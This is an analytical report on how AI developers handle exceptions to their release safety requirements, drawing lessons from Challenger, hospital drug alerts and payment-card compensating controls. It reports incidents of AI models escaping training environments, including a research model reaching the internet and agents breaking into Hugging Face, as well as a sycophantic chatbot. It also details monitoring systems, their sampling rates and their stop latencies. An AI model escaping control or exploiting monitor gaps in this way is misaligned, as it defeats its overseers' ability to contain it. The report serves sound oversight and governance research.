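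Vaughan replies that the commission heard a biased sample. Fifteen working engineers took part in that evening's conference call, and the commission took testimony from only the seven who had opposed the launch. That complicates the story of good engineers and bad managers, but nearly half the engineers on the call still objected.

Her claim that NASA followed its rules also fits the six waivers better than it fits Challenger's last flight. The rules required Marshall to report the constraint to the level above, but it did not, and nobody recorded a waiver for that flight. The commissioners found no mention of the constraint or its waivers in any briefing document from the flight readiness reviews, where the extra review should have been recorded.

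The idea of normalised deviance also comes from a disaster, and such deviance is harder to recognise beforehand. NASA gave more than 700 shuttle parts the same criticality rating as the booster joints, and engineering charts used the words "acceptable risk" for other parts too. An observer in 1984 would have struggled to tell which of these decisions were normalised deviance and which were engineers learning sensibly about a new machine. Feynman's test is whether people understood why an anomaly happened before they accepted it, which is better than judging by the outcome. NASA did not understand why the O-rings in the joints eroded. The night before the Challenger launch, managers compared temperatures only for flights with ring damage and saw no pattern. In the full record, the rings were damaged on all four of the colder flights and three of the 20 warmer ones. If temperature had made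 no difference, the seven flights with damage would have included all four cold ones only about 0.3 per cent of the time.

### Drug alerts, where software counts the overrides

Hospitals have far more data on overrides than NASA did. When a doctor prescribes a drug that could interact badly with another, the software shows an alert, which the doctor can accept or override. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, counted 7,098 such alerts for inpatients at a Saudi hospital in 2020. Doctors overrode 6,551, about 92 per cent. That rate is high, but *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts* cites rates of up to 90 per cent in earlier research.

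False alarms are a large part of why clinicians override alerts. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how they can make overriding a habit, so that clinicians also dismiss alerts that could have prevented harm. Other causes include alerts with little clinical relevance, poor visual design and inconsistent databases.

An override rate doesn't show how many of the overrides were mistakes. Suppose that 80 of every 1,000 alerts are genuine. A careful doctor who accepts those 80 and overrides the rest has an override rate of 92 per cent. A doctor who overrides 92 per cent of alerts without reading them has the same rate, but dismisses about 74 of the 80 genuine ones.

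The reasons doctors gave at the Saudi hospital suggest that many of them were not simply ignoring the alerts. In about three-fifths of overrides, they said they would follow the alert's advice, either by monitoring the patient (33 per cent) or by adjusting the dose (27 per cent). The stated reasons don't show whether they did, and someone would have to review the patients' records to judge which overrides were appropriate.

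If every harmless override made the next one easier, override rates should climb over time. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* provides a rare five-year series. The alerts warned doctors about prescribing common painkillers (NSAIDs) to patients whose genes affect how they break these drugs down. Doctors overrode 40 per cent of the alerts in 2020, 36 per cent in 2021, 34 per cent in 2022, 38 per cent in 2023 and 40 per cent in 2024, with no statistically significant change. They were also selective:

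| Patients | Alerts | Overridden |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2,361 | 37% |
| Had a previous NSAID | 1,412 | 60% |
| Had no previous NSAID | 949 | 4% |
| Intermediate metabolisers (break the drug down more slowly) | 2,019 | 39% |
| Poor metabolisers (break it down slowest) | 342 | 30% |

Doctors overrode the alert less often when the patient's genes made the drug riskier, which is a sensible use of an exception. The difference in override rates between patients who had taken such a painkiller before and those who had not is harder to interpret. A doctor may reasonably conclude that a patient who has already tolerated a drug can take it again. But this may also be NASA's reasoning, that the absence of harm last time justifies the same risk this time. A patient's own history is better evidence than the previous flight of a rocket that nobody fully understood, but it is still weak evidence about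 harms that are rare or slow to develop.

### Why a rule may need exceptions

A company could avoid setting precedents by refusing all exceptions. The usual objection is that staff would then break the rule in secret. A team with a deadline might repeat a test until the model passed, or redefine what counts as a failure, and the company would not find out. Direct evidence for this is scarce because successful concealment goes unrecorded. Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval, which shows that people sometimes bypass a gate even when they could have asked for an exception.

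The closing of the O-ring problem supports the same conclusion. A commissioner suggested to Russell that somebody did not want "to be bothered with flight-by-flight reviews". NASA allowed exceptions, but staff still looked for a way to get the problem off the list. An exception procedure therefore has to be less trouble than evading it, but hard enough that people don't grant exceptions automatically. That is a risk when one person can grant them on his own authority, as Mulloy could.

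Many exceptions are justified, because a gate with many blocking tests will stop some harmless models by chance. Repeated waivers of the same requirement are a better sign that a rule is decaying than the total number of exceptions. A company that has waived a requirement six times in a row should either meet it or, if the requirement is wrong, change it openly.

The reasons for exceptions also matter. If an exception is granted because the last release went well, rather than because of new evidence about the model being released, it can be used to justify the next exception without anyone learning anything in between.

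### How far this applies to AI releases

Shuttle flights were similar to one another, since they used the same basic joint. New AI models differ from their predecessors and are usually more capable, so a release that goes well is even weaker evidence about the next one. Suppose the risk starts at 2 per cent and grows by one percentage point with each release. A company still has an 81 per cent chance that its first five releases go well, almost the same as for ten releases at a constant 2 per cent, but the sixth release carries a risk of 7 per cent.

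Harm from an AI release is also harder to detect. Everyone could see what happened to Challenger, but a model can harm people for months before anyone connects the cases. The version of GPT-4o that OpenAI restored in April 2025 was also sycophantic. OpenAI had released it in March without much alarm, and a company that counted that release as a success would learn the wrong lesson from it.

However, a company can withdraw a hosted model. OpenAI replaced the April update in about a day, whereas nobody could recall a shuttle after its boosters had lit. An exception for a hosted model is therefore less dangerous, provided someone notices the harm and it is reversible.

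The published record gives only hints of whether AI developers are gradually relaxing their release rules. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 Instant in 2025 and GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026 although some of their mental health or self-harm scores had fallen, and both times it cited reassuring data from live users. Two similar decisions could be the start of a precedent. But OpenAI relied on data about the model in question and did not argue that an earlier release had turned out fine. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and it tightened its controls after one of its models broke into Hugging Face. The tighter controls fit Dillon and Tinsley's view that organisations seem to learn more easily from obvious failures than from near misses.

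Studies of developers' promises also leave open what repeated exceptions do to a rule. Stelling and colleagues scored only written frameworks, twelve in all. A company that adopted the best practices from all of them would score 54 per cent, three times the median. The researchers also found many commitments so vague that it is difficult to tell whether a company has kept them. This makes drift hard to detect, because a company can relax its interpretation of a vague commitment without breaking it or asking for an exception.

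*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) is closer to a study of adherence, but it covers companies' promises to the US government, not their own release thresholds. Keeping those promises would not show that a company had obeyed its gate.

A researcher measuring drift would need to follow one requirement at one developer through a series of releases, recording the threshold, result, decision and reason each time. The Rogers Commission could reconstruct such a series because it had the power to demand NASA's documents, but it did so only after seven people had died. AI developers rarely publish these details, and OpenAI has changed its mental health tests between releases, so the scores it does publish don't form a continuous series.

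## Controls on a system released under an exception

A company that releases a model despite a failed requirement usually attaches conditions to make up for the failure. Security specialists call these substitute safeguards compensating controls. The most exact definition comes from the payment card industry's detailed rules on protecting customers' card details.

### The payment-card tests

Under the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), a business may use a compensating control only if a legitimate and documented technical or business constraint prevents it from meeting a requirement as written. The substitute must also:

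1. meet the intent and rigour of the original requirement
2. give a similar level of defence
3. go "above and beyond" the other requirements, so that a business gets no credit for something it already had to do
4. address the additional risk of not meeting the requirement
5. work now and in the future, since it can't make up for a task the business missed in the past.

For example, a business must encrypt administrators' passwords when it sends them across a network. If it can't, it may not substitute complex passwords or lockouts after failed attempts, because the standard already requires both and neither stops an eavesdropper from reading an unencrypted password. But if a business can't repair a security flaw because the supplier hasn't issued a fix, it could divide up its network, let only the necessary devices connect to the vulnerable part, and monitor all the traffic that reaches it.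 Together, these measures might be an acceptable substitute for the repair.

The constraint has to be genuine. The PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI DSS v4.0 Compensating Controls vs Customized Approach* describes the typical case as an old system that a business can't update. *All About INFI*, a presentation for the council by O'Connor and Bloomfield, rules out business convenience and poor planning as constraints.

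For each compensating control, the business fills in a worksheet with the constraint, the original objective, the additional risk, and how it tested the substitute and will keep it working. An assessor reviews the control every year and has to judge it in its setting, because a control that works in one business may fail in another. The PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI SSC Publishes New Guidance on Compensating Controls and the Customized Approach* explains that an assessor who helped design a control can't assess it.

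### A substitute for a failed AI test

These tests work well for an AI release when the failed requirement is numerical. The hypothetical misuse monitor misses 180 attacks a month, but the requirement allows only 100. A substitute control has to prevent the other 80, so the company could add a second monitor that catches about 44 per cent of the attacks the first one misses, or admit fewer users.

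The company would have to test the second monitor on attacks that get past the first. Suppose each monitor misses 10 per cent of all attacks. If their failures are independent, 1 per cent of attacks get past both, but if both miss the same attacks, 10 per cent do. OpenAI wrote in November 2026 that it uses several layers of protection to depend less on any single one, but extra layers add protection only to the extent that they fail in different ways.

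Under the payment-card tests, the company also couldn't count its bans on abusive accounts as a substitute if its own rules already required them. A launch date it chose itself would hardly qualify as a constraint.

The tests are harder to apply to OpenAI's actual rule for High models, because leadership can judge a substitute sufficient without anyone having to identify it as one. The payment-card standard has a separate route, the customized approach, for a business that chooses to meet a requirement's objective in its own way. The business has to analyse the risk, test its control and give the evidence to an assessor, who devises further tests. OpenAI's framework gives the company similar freedom but doesn't require it to convince an outside assessor.

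### When nobody knows the risk

A company can show that a substitute matches the original safeguard only if it knows what the risk is. A business that handles card data knows that thieves want card numbers, but a company whose testers feel that a model is "off" can't fill in the worksheet's entry for additional risk. It also has no original safeguard to compare a substitute with.

Some controls can help even when the company doesn't know what the harm will be. It can release the model to fewer people, monitor its use to find problems sooner, and keep the ability to withdraw it. These controls can limit an unknown harm, but they don't show that the release is as safe as one that met every requirement.

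### Staged release

In a staged release, a company gives a new model to a small share of its users and expands in steps if nothing seems wrong. The expected harm before withdrawal is roughly

harm = harm rate × users × share exposed × days until withdrawal

where the harm rate is the number of harmful incidents per exposed user per day. The table compares two releases of a hypothetical chatbot with 500 million daily users and a harm rate of one in a million.

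| | Full release | Release to 1% of users |
|---|---|---|
| Users exposed | 500 million | 5 million |
| Days until withdrawal | 4 | 10 |
| Days of exposure, summed over users | 2 billion | 50 million |
| Expected incidents | 2,000 | 50 |

The small release lasts more than twice as long but does a fortieth of the harm. It would have to run for 400 days to do as much. The harm rate is the same in both columns and cancels out, so the company can make this comparison without knowing the rate, and staging is useful against a harm that nobody has defined.

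The fortyfold difference depends on the company finding the problem within ten days, but rare harms take longer to appear in a small group. Suppose the company notices a problem only after 100 incidents, then needs three days to confirm it and withdraw the model. At full release, the first 100 incidents take about five hours, and another 1,500 follow before the withdrawal. At 1 per cent, the first 100 take 20 days, and only 15 more follow. The totals are 1,600 and 115, a fourteenfold difference. Staging reduces only the harm between discovery and withdrawal, because the first 100 incidents happen either way.

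For a harm a thousand times rarer, the 1 per cent release would produce one incident every 200 days, and a ten-day trial would have only about a 5 per cent chance of producing any. Even if no incident occurs in the trial, and somebody would have recognised it if one had, the company can be 95 per cent confident only that the rate is below about six per 100 million users per day, which would still allow up to 30 incidents a day at full release.

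A ten-day trial also can't reveal harms that take months to develop or that affect people outside the trial. OpenAI first released Astra to a limited set of organisations, and a software company's engineers are more likely to notice faulty code than a harmful influence on lonely teenagers.

A staged release fails if the company watches the wrong signal. OpenAI first tested its April 2025 update to GPT-4o on a small group of users, but it counted the users' approval in the update's favour. A company can reduce this risk by reading a random sample of the trial conversations and comparing the new model's answers with the old model's, instead of relying on ratings alone.

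The main drawback of staging is that everyone else has to wait, including people the model would have helped. Staging also requires the company to run two versions side by side.

### Restricted access

A company can also limit who uses a model, or which features they can use. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reported that in expert-led tests, Astra found unknown vulnerabilities in a web browser and in the core of an operating system, and built working exploits for them. Fried's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI planned to release Astra broadly, but kept its most powerful cybersecurity features for a limited group of testers.

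OpenAI had already restricted its own staff's use of Astra. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists isolated test environments, limited network and tool access, and stronger protection and encryption of the model's weights. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone would need them to run a copy of the model.

OpenAI acknowledged that stronger safeguards could sometimes interfere with legitimate work, according to The New Indian Express' *OpenAI to launch Astra with tougher safeguards after rogue agent incident*. For example, a security engineer outside the trusted group might be unable to get Astra's help testing an employer's own systems.

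Some critics think that restrictions hurt defenders more than attackers. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns* quotes Nick Mo, who runs Ridge Security Technology, arguing that criminals already use freely downloadable models with abilities similar to Astra's. His comparison is doubtful because OpenAI had not yet released Astra.

In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) models the objection mathematically. The model assumes that people without access eventually get an adequate substitute, such as a rival's model, and that adversaries and defenders each have a constant chance per unit of time of getting one. Under restriction, adversaries have the capability for longer than defenders, on average, if they find substitutes faster. In Commey's baseline, sophisticated adversaries take an average of 1.05 years to find a substitute and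 defenders take 1.43. After a year, an adversary has a 61 per cent chance of having one and a defender has a 50 per cent chance. Immediate release would raise an adversary's chance of having the capability at that point by 39 percentage points and a defender's by 50.

Release could still be the worse choice, because opportunistic attackers, who lack the means to find a substitute, would gain almost the full benefit of the new model, and the damage they do could outweigh the defenders' gain. The baseline times are also assumptions. But a company that restricts a model should estimate how long each group will take to get something equivalent, because the restriction achieves little against attackers who already have an equivalent.

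More basically, these controls require somebody to decide which people or features are dangerous. OpenAI could restrict Astra's cyber features because it had tested them. If a model harms ordinary users in a way nobody foresaw, the company won't know which feature to restrict, and an identity check meant to keep out criminals will let those users in.

### How release conditions compare

The share of users exposed is a crude measure when a few skilled attackers can do most of the damage. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) takes account of who gets access. For each type of cybercrime, it multiplies the number of additional attacks that AI makes possible each year by the chance that an attack succeeds, the damage it does, and an exposure factor for the way the company releases the model.

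Public access through an API, a connection that lets other software use a hosted model, has a factor of 1. Publishing the weights has a factor of 2, because people can copy and modify the model without limit. Safety filters reduce the factor for public API access to between 0.45 and 0.60. Access for vetted customers has a factor of 0.001 for the least skilled attackers but 0.09 for the most skilled, who are harder to screen out.

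The table shows the results for a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The range reflects estimates of total annual cybercrime damage without AI, which run from $100 billion to $1 trillion.

| Release condition | Additional harm per year, central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | $135.8 billion | $27.2–271.6 billion |
| Public API | $67.9 billion | $13.6–135.8 billion |
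| Public API with safety filters | $39.3 billion | $7.9–78.7 billion |
| Vetted customers only | $0.32 billion | $0.06–0.63 billion |
| Internal use only | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

Safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5 per cent of its level under public access to keep the central estimate under $1 billion a year. The $1 billion figure comes from Californian law, which applies it to damage from a single incident, so it is only a rough guide to an acceptable yearly total. Vetted access meets the target in the table, but would miss it if screening let through a little over three times as much exposure as Anterola and colleagues assume.

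These numbers are illustrative. Anterola and colleagues chose the exposure factors themselves, without measurements or citations, and warn against using their figures for release decisions without independent validation. The ranking of release conditions is therefore largely an assumption of the model. They also leave out the help AI gives defenders, though about 73 per cent of the $67.9 billion comes from common crimes such as phishing and email fraud, against which defensive AI may be most effective. They are confident only that the harm from public access exceeds $1 billion across the whole range, and even this depends on how many additional attacks they assume.

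The method is still useful for identifying what an auditor should measure, such as how often identity checks admit the wrong people and how often monitors miss misuse. But it requires an estimate of the damage each successful attack does. Anterola and colleagues could not estimate this for biological attacks because there was too little evidence, and no estimate would be possible for a harm that has not been defined.

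### Monitoring

Monitoring reduces harm if it helps people discover problems sooner. OpenAI published several relevant figures in 2026, mostly about research and internal use.

| When | Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| August | Aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes; adds about 20% to computing | Reinforcement learning on the most capable models, and Astra's use of tools |
| September | Alert within 15 minutes; a person reviewed it 3 minutes later | One incident during training |
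| October | Alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped | A replay of the Hugging Face incident |
| November | No further output after at most 35 seconds | Research jobs that someone has ordered to stop |

Constantin reports that the August system uses classifiers, small programs that sort a model's activity into safe and suspicious, and that they sample every token. If the 20 per cent is added to the ordinary computing, a fixed set of machines does about 17 per cent less other work. OpenAI made the system mandatory for reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

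NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes a more elaborate system that OpenAI published on 29 October. An initial screening looks for suspicious patterns in the model's internal activity, and OpenAI accepts false alarms at this stage to miss less. An AI reviewer then reads the flagged activity, including the model's reasoning and tool use. If the reviewer finds something suspicious, another AI agent reconstructs what happened and can run code to check the evidence. People respond to the most serious cases. Frontier training runs and employees' use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, go directly to the AI reviewer.

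OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5 per cent of the activity that passes the initial screening. This sample can pick up behaviour that the screening wasn't built to detect. A behaviour that occurs once has a 5 per cent chance of being in the sample, but one that occurs in 45 separate pieces of activity has about a 90 per cent chance of appearing at least once. The reviewer still has to recognise the problem. It looks for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate tests, so it might read a conversation full of harmful flattery and find nothing to report.

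In the replay of the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's new monitoring system raised an alert more than 30 hours before the agents broke into Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. But OpenAI built the system knowing what had happened, so the replay is weaker evidence of how quickly it would detect a new problem.

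A monitor can also become less effective when the model changes, as OpenAI's reasoning monitor did with Astra. Under the payment-card tests, a company that relied on such a monitor as a compensating control would have to keep it effective after the assessment. For AI, that means testing the monitor again on each new model.

Extending this kind of monitoring to the public could also expose private conversations to the provider. Some harm happens outside the conversation. For example, a monitor can flag bad medical advice but can't detect whether the user followed it.

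### Stopping and rollback

An alert reduces harm only if someone acts on it. In September 2026, a research model exploited a configuration error during training and reached the internet. OpenAI's monitors detected this and a person acknowledged the alert, but the training run did not stop automatically as expected. Staff were unsure whether to stop it, and they shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

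In November OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system for stopping research jobs. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that each job gets its own identifier. Whenever a job requests output from a model, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether the job still has permission. A person or a monitoring system can stop the job by withdrawing that permission. The rest of the job's code may keep running, but it gets no more output from the model. The withdrawal can take up to 35 seconds to take effect because the software stores recent permissions for a short time to cope with the number of requests.

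If Control Room breaks down, every research job loses access to its model. This "fail-closed" design prevents a fault from leaving the models running without a way to stop them, but a fault can also halt all of OpenAI's research that depends on the models.

CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the 35 seconds start only when Control Room receives the instruction. In the September incident, if staff had decided to stop the run immediately after the three-minute wait for a reviewer, it would have stopped about 19 minutes after the problem began. If they had hesitated for two and a half hours, Control Room would have made almost no difference. OpenAI now automatically pauses a job if its model reaches the internet, but a harm that nobody has defined cannot trigger an automatic stop, so a person still has to decide whether to stop the job.

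CIOL adds that OpenAI has not published independent test results for Control Room or the number of jobs it has stopped because of false alerts. The 35-second limit doesn't apply to the public versions of OpenAI's models, which have separate systems for taking them down.

A company usually has to roll a public model back to an earlier version, which took OpenAI about 24 hours with the April 2025 update. A 35-second rollback would have shortened the episode from about five days to four, because OpenAI spent most of that time noticing the problem and deciding what to do. A rollback also needs a safe version to return to, and the one OpenAI restored was itself sycophantic. Withdrawing a model also doesn't undo the harm it has already done. Attackers still have the files they stole, and they can keep using an exploit after they lose access to the model that wrote it.

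### Releases that nobody can reverse

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can keep a copy, so the number of days until withdrawal in the exposure formula has no upper limit. The developer also can't hold exposure at 1 per cent of users, because the first recipients can pass the files on. Nor can it monitor what people do with copies on their own machines.

Open weights let users keep their data private and researchers examine the model directly, and nobody has to depend on a single company's service. Commey compares controlled access, open weights with safeguards, open weights with minimal restrictions, and early access for selected defenders. Sophisticated users can remove the safeguards from an open model, but the default settings may still deter casual misuse. Each policy comes out best under some assumptions, and how often it does depends strongly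 on the range of assumptions Commey considers. Commey's model assumes a weight for irreversible harm, so it can't determine what that weight should be.

Giving defenders a head start works only if they put protections in place before adversaries get a substitute and before the public release. If defenders need three months on average, and the time until adversaries get a substitute follows Commey's baseline, a six-month head start has about a 74 per cent chance of working, and a one-month head start has about a 27 per cent chance. These figures apply to a danger the defenders understand, since they can't prepare for a harm that nobody has identified.

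The release of a hosted model can also become irreversible if someone steals the model's weights, which is a good reason for OpenAI to encrypt Astra's. A developer that intends to publish a model's weights could first host the model for several months, while the developer can still withdraw it. That trial would reveal some problems, but not those of the modified versions that other people would make later.

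If a company grants an exception for an open-weight model, an expiry date has no effect on copies people already have.

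## Who approves an exception and who checks it

Release conditions limit harm only if the people who set them judge the risk honestly, but the people who ask for an exception usually want to launch. A company can correct for this by setting rules for who may approve an exception, how long it lasts, how staff record objections, and what outsiders can check.

### Approvers and owners

If the executive who approves an exception is also responsible for launching on time, refusing the request means missing their own deadline. A company can avoid this conflict by giving the decision to someone who isn't responsible for the launch date. After the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, investigators recommended that NASA create an independent technical authority to control the technical requirements and every waiver of them. The authority would get its funding directly from NASA headquarters and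 have no responsibility for schedule or cost. NASA later set up technical authorities along these lines.

In civil aviation, the regulator also decides how much risk is acceptable. Ziosi and colleagues point out that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), not individual companies, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. AI developers mostly set their own limits on acceptable risk.

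The chipmaker NVIDIA partly separates the roles. It sorts its models into five risk tiers, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The head of a business unit must approve a model in the fourth tier, and an independent committee, such as the company's AI ethics committee, must approve one in the fifth. A business unit head presumably wants the product to ship, so the conflict of interest remains for every model below the top tier.

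An independent approver also has to use its power to refuse. When OpenAI restructured, state attorneys general secured commitments that left its nonprofit in control of certain safety decisions, including how quickly to resume training after an incident. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, sees early signs that the nonprofit is not exercising the oversight those commitments were meant to ensure. The group is a critic of OpenAI, and its claim is hard to verify because outsiders can't observe the board's discussions.

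Once a committee has accepted a risk, nobody may feel responsible for it. A company can address this by naming a risk owner. Many industries keep a risk register, a list that gives each risk a priority, an owner and a plan for reducing it. The owner of an exception would watch the risk after launch and make sure the company met the exception's conditions. The owner also needs the authority to restrict or withdraw the model, because otherwise they could be blamed for harm they had no power to stop.

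### Expiry dates and renewals

An exception with no end date can become permanent because nobody looks at it again. Airlines may fly with certain equipment out of order, but each item has a repair deadline. Under European rules, the standard deadlines are 3, 10 or 120 days, depending on the item. With the regulator's approval, an airline may adopt a procedure for extending a deadline once, by no more than the original period, and only if events beyond the airline's control prevented the repair.

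The hypothetical misuse monitor that misses its requirement lets through 80 extra attacks a month. If the exception lasts three months and the company can renew it only once, the total can't exceed 480. Without an expiry date, the total would reach 960 in the first year and keep growing. A limit on renewals also prevents a series like the six consecutive waivers before Challenger's last flight.

An exception's expiry date has little effect unless something happens automatically when it arrives. By then millions of people may depend on the model, and withdrawing it will look more drastic than extending the exception. When granting an exception, the company could decide that once it expires, only a small group of users will have access to the model until the model meets the requirement.

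### Dissent and publication

Objections tend to lose detail, or disappear, as a decision moves up an organisation. At the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, an employee who disagrees with a document under review can file a written "non-concurrence", which goes with the document to the person who signs it. Employees can also submit a differing professional opinion, which a panel reviews, and can appeal the outcome.

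OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* covers violations of the law and intentional violations of the company's AI safety policies. *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), an assessment by the whistleblowing group AIWI, called it the most comprehensive policy of its kind among frontier AI companies. But an exception approved by the right executive may not violate any policy. An engineer who thought the decision was unwise would have to report it under the policy's general invitation to raise other kinds of misconduct. A dissent procedure suits such disagreements better, because it doesn't require anyone to accuse a colleague of misconduct.

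If a company publishes the exceptions it grants, outsiders can learn about them and compare them with earlier ones. A company that wants an exemption from an FAA rule has to explain why the exemption would serve the public interest and how the company would keep an equivalent level of safety. The FAA normally publishes a summary of the request and invites comments before it decides. It can skip publication and comments for good cause, but has to consider whether the exemption would set a precedent. An AI developer could similarly publish the requirement, the shortfall, the conditions and the expiry date for each exception, leaving out details that would help attackers.

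### Who validates the decision

All these controls still depend on the company keeping honest records. Bengio and colleagues found that "no established mechanism currently exists" for validating developers' risk acceptance decisions before release. They also found no standardised external audits and few outside assessments of whether developers comply with their own frameworks.

Outsiders have gained more access since the report came out in February 2026. But a few reviews by invitation are not an established mechanism, and the closest precedents examined decisions that had already been made. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage its work. METR saw internal evidence that Anthropic had used to decide that Claude Opus 4 was below a threshold for autonomy. It also asked Anthropic to confirm the assumptions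 its review would depend on, but could not publish the answers.

In May, METR (2026) published a review of the argument in Anthropic's February risk report about the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines its updated review anticipated. An outside reviewer can therefore influence a company's stated justification, though here the model had already been public for months.

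Auditors also need to see more than the exception log. Suppose a company makes 50 releases in a year and overrides the gate for two of them without recording it. An auditor who reads only the log will find neither. One who examines ten releases at random has a 36 per cent chance of picking at least one of them, and one who examines 25 has a 76 per cent chance. Comparing the test results for all 50 releases with the requirements would be better, and a program could do it if the company kept its results in a consistent form.

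### What the law reaches

Companies can voluntarily follow the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help them comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. As Ziosi and colleagues explain, signatories have to include a safety margin in their criteria for acceptable risk, to account for tests that underestimate what a model can do, improvements after testing and safeguards that users get around. They also have to give their reasons for deploying a model. The researchers found that developers often leave out the safety margin.

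The Code doesn't allow a company to waive its own criteria. If the risk is unacceptable, the company has to reduce it or keep the model off the market. But the company writes the criteria and judges whether the model meets them, so it may be able to avoid needing a waiver. OpenAI promises in its Frontier Governance Framework to reconsider its report on each of its most capable models every six months, and to update the report if something has materially undermined the case for accepting the risk. Unlike an expiry date, this review doesn't automatically restrict the model.

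The Code also comes closest to covering unmeasured harms, because signatories must look for systemic risks beyond the four it specifies. OpenAI's framework describes a process for identifying risks but lists only the same four.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. An exception could therefore break the law if it contradicts the framework, but not if the framework permits it. OpenAI has designated the Frontier Governance Framework, not the Preparedness Framework, as its framework under the Act. A decision that went against only the Preparedness Framework might not violate the Act, although the two documents refer to each other and a court might read them together. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

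New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it did not govern any release in 2026. Its final version largely follows California's approach and also requires developers to report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. Illinois has a law on audits. The reach of such a law depends on what it requires auditors to compare.

| Law | An exception | A rewritten threshold | An unmeasured harm |
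|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Company must justify the release under its own criteria | Company must explain the change | Company must search for other systemic risks |
| California | Covered if it breaks the published framework | Company must publish the change and its reasons | Not covered |
| New York (from 2027) | Much as in California | Much as in California | Not covered in advance, though incident reports may reveal one |
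| Illinois | Covered if auditors compare releases with the rules | Covered if auditors compare old and new rules | Covered only if auditors may look beyond the rules |

Neither the EU Code nor California's Act requires a company to get outside approval before a release. Exceptions for internal use may receive even less scrutiny. Ziosi and colleagues cite researchers who suspect that companies may have little internal governance for such decisions, and OpenAI's framework covers internal use only in some cases.

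Regulators can still act after something goes wrong. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

### OpenAI's preparedness team

In 2026 OpenAI disbanded its dedicated team for assessing whether its models could cause a catastrophe, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*, which draws on the Financial Times. Senior staff in separate teams took over areas such as biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI described the cuts as part of a "streamlining process" before its stock market flotation. Sam Altman had asked employees to drop "side quests" and concentrate on ChatGPT.

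The change doesn't necessarily weaken OpenAI's gate. The Safety Advisory Group makes the recommendations on releases, and giving each area to a senior person makes it clear who is responsible for it. Specialists who work alongside the engineers may also hear about problems earlier.

But members of a separate team had a manager whose main job was to assess risk. It is unclear whether the new owners report to people with launch dates to meet. If they do, OpenAI has brought back the conflict of interest that an independent approver is supposed to remove. Dividing the work by area also leaves nobody responsible for harms that fall outside every area. Someone responsible for biology or cybersecurity, for example, would have had no reason to investigate the flattery in GPT-4o. OpenAI justified the change on grounds of efficiency and focus, and did not claim that it would improve risk assessment.

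### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside a company, with access to its staff and systems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model misses risks that arise while a company uses it internally and risks that depend on the company's procedures. An override is a failure of procedure, so testing the model could not detect it.

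On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to embedded evaluators. Sam Altman then promised "employee-like access" at OpenAI. Both companies later signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes a pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR had begun to receive such access. Clubic's French report *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* gives the terms for METR's team of six. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies how models work internally. Apollo Research's terms are the best documented. According to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it also has a team of six,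 which will stay for four months.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to that of staff who assess risk, but not customer data, privileged legal exchanges or model architecture | Selected models, training data, records and monitoring systems |
| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with a colleague | Approved staff; OpenAI must be told before substantive talks with others |
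| Publication | No veto; Anthropic can redact only narrow categories fixed in advance | OpenAI can ask to redact confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Disputes over redactions | METR can object publicly | Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions |

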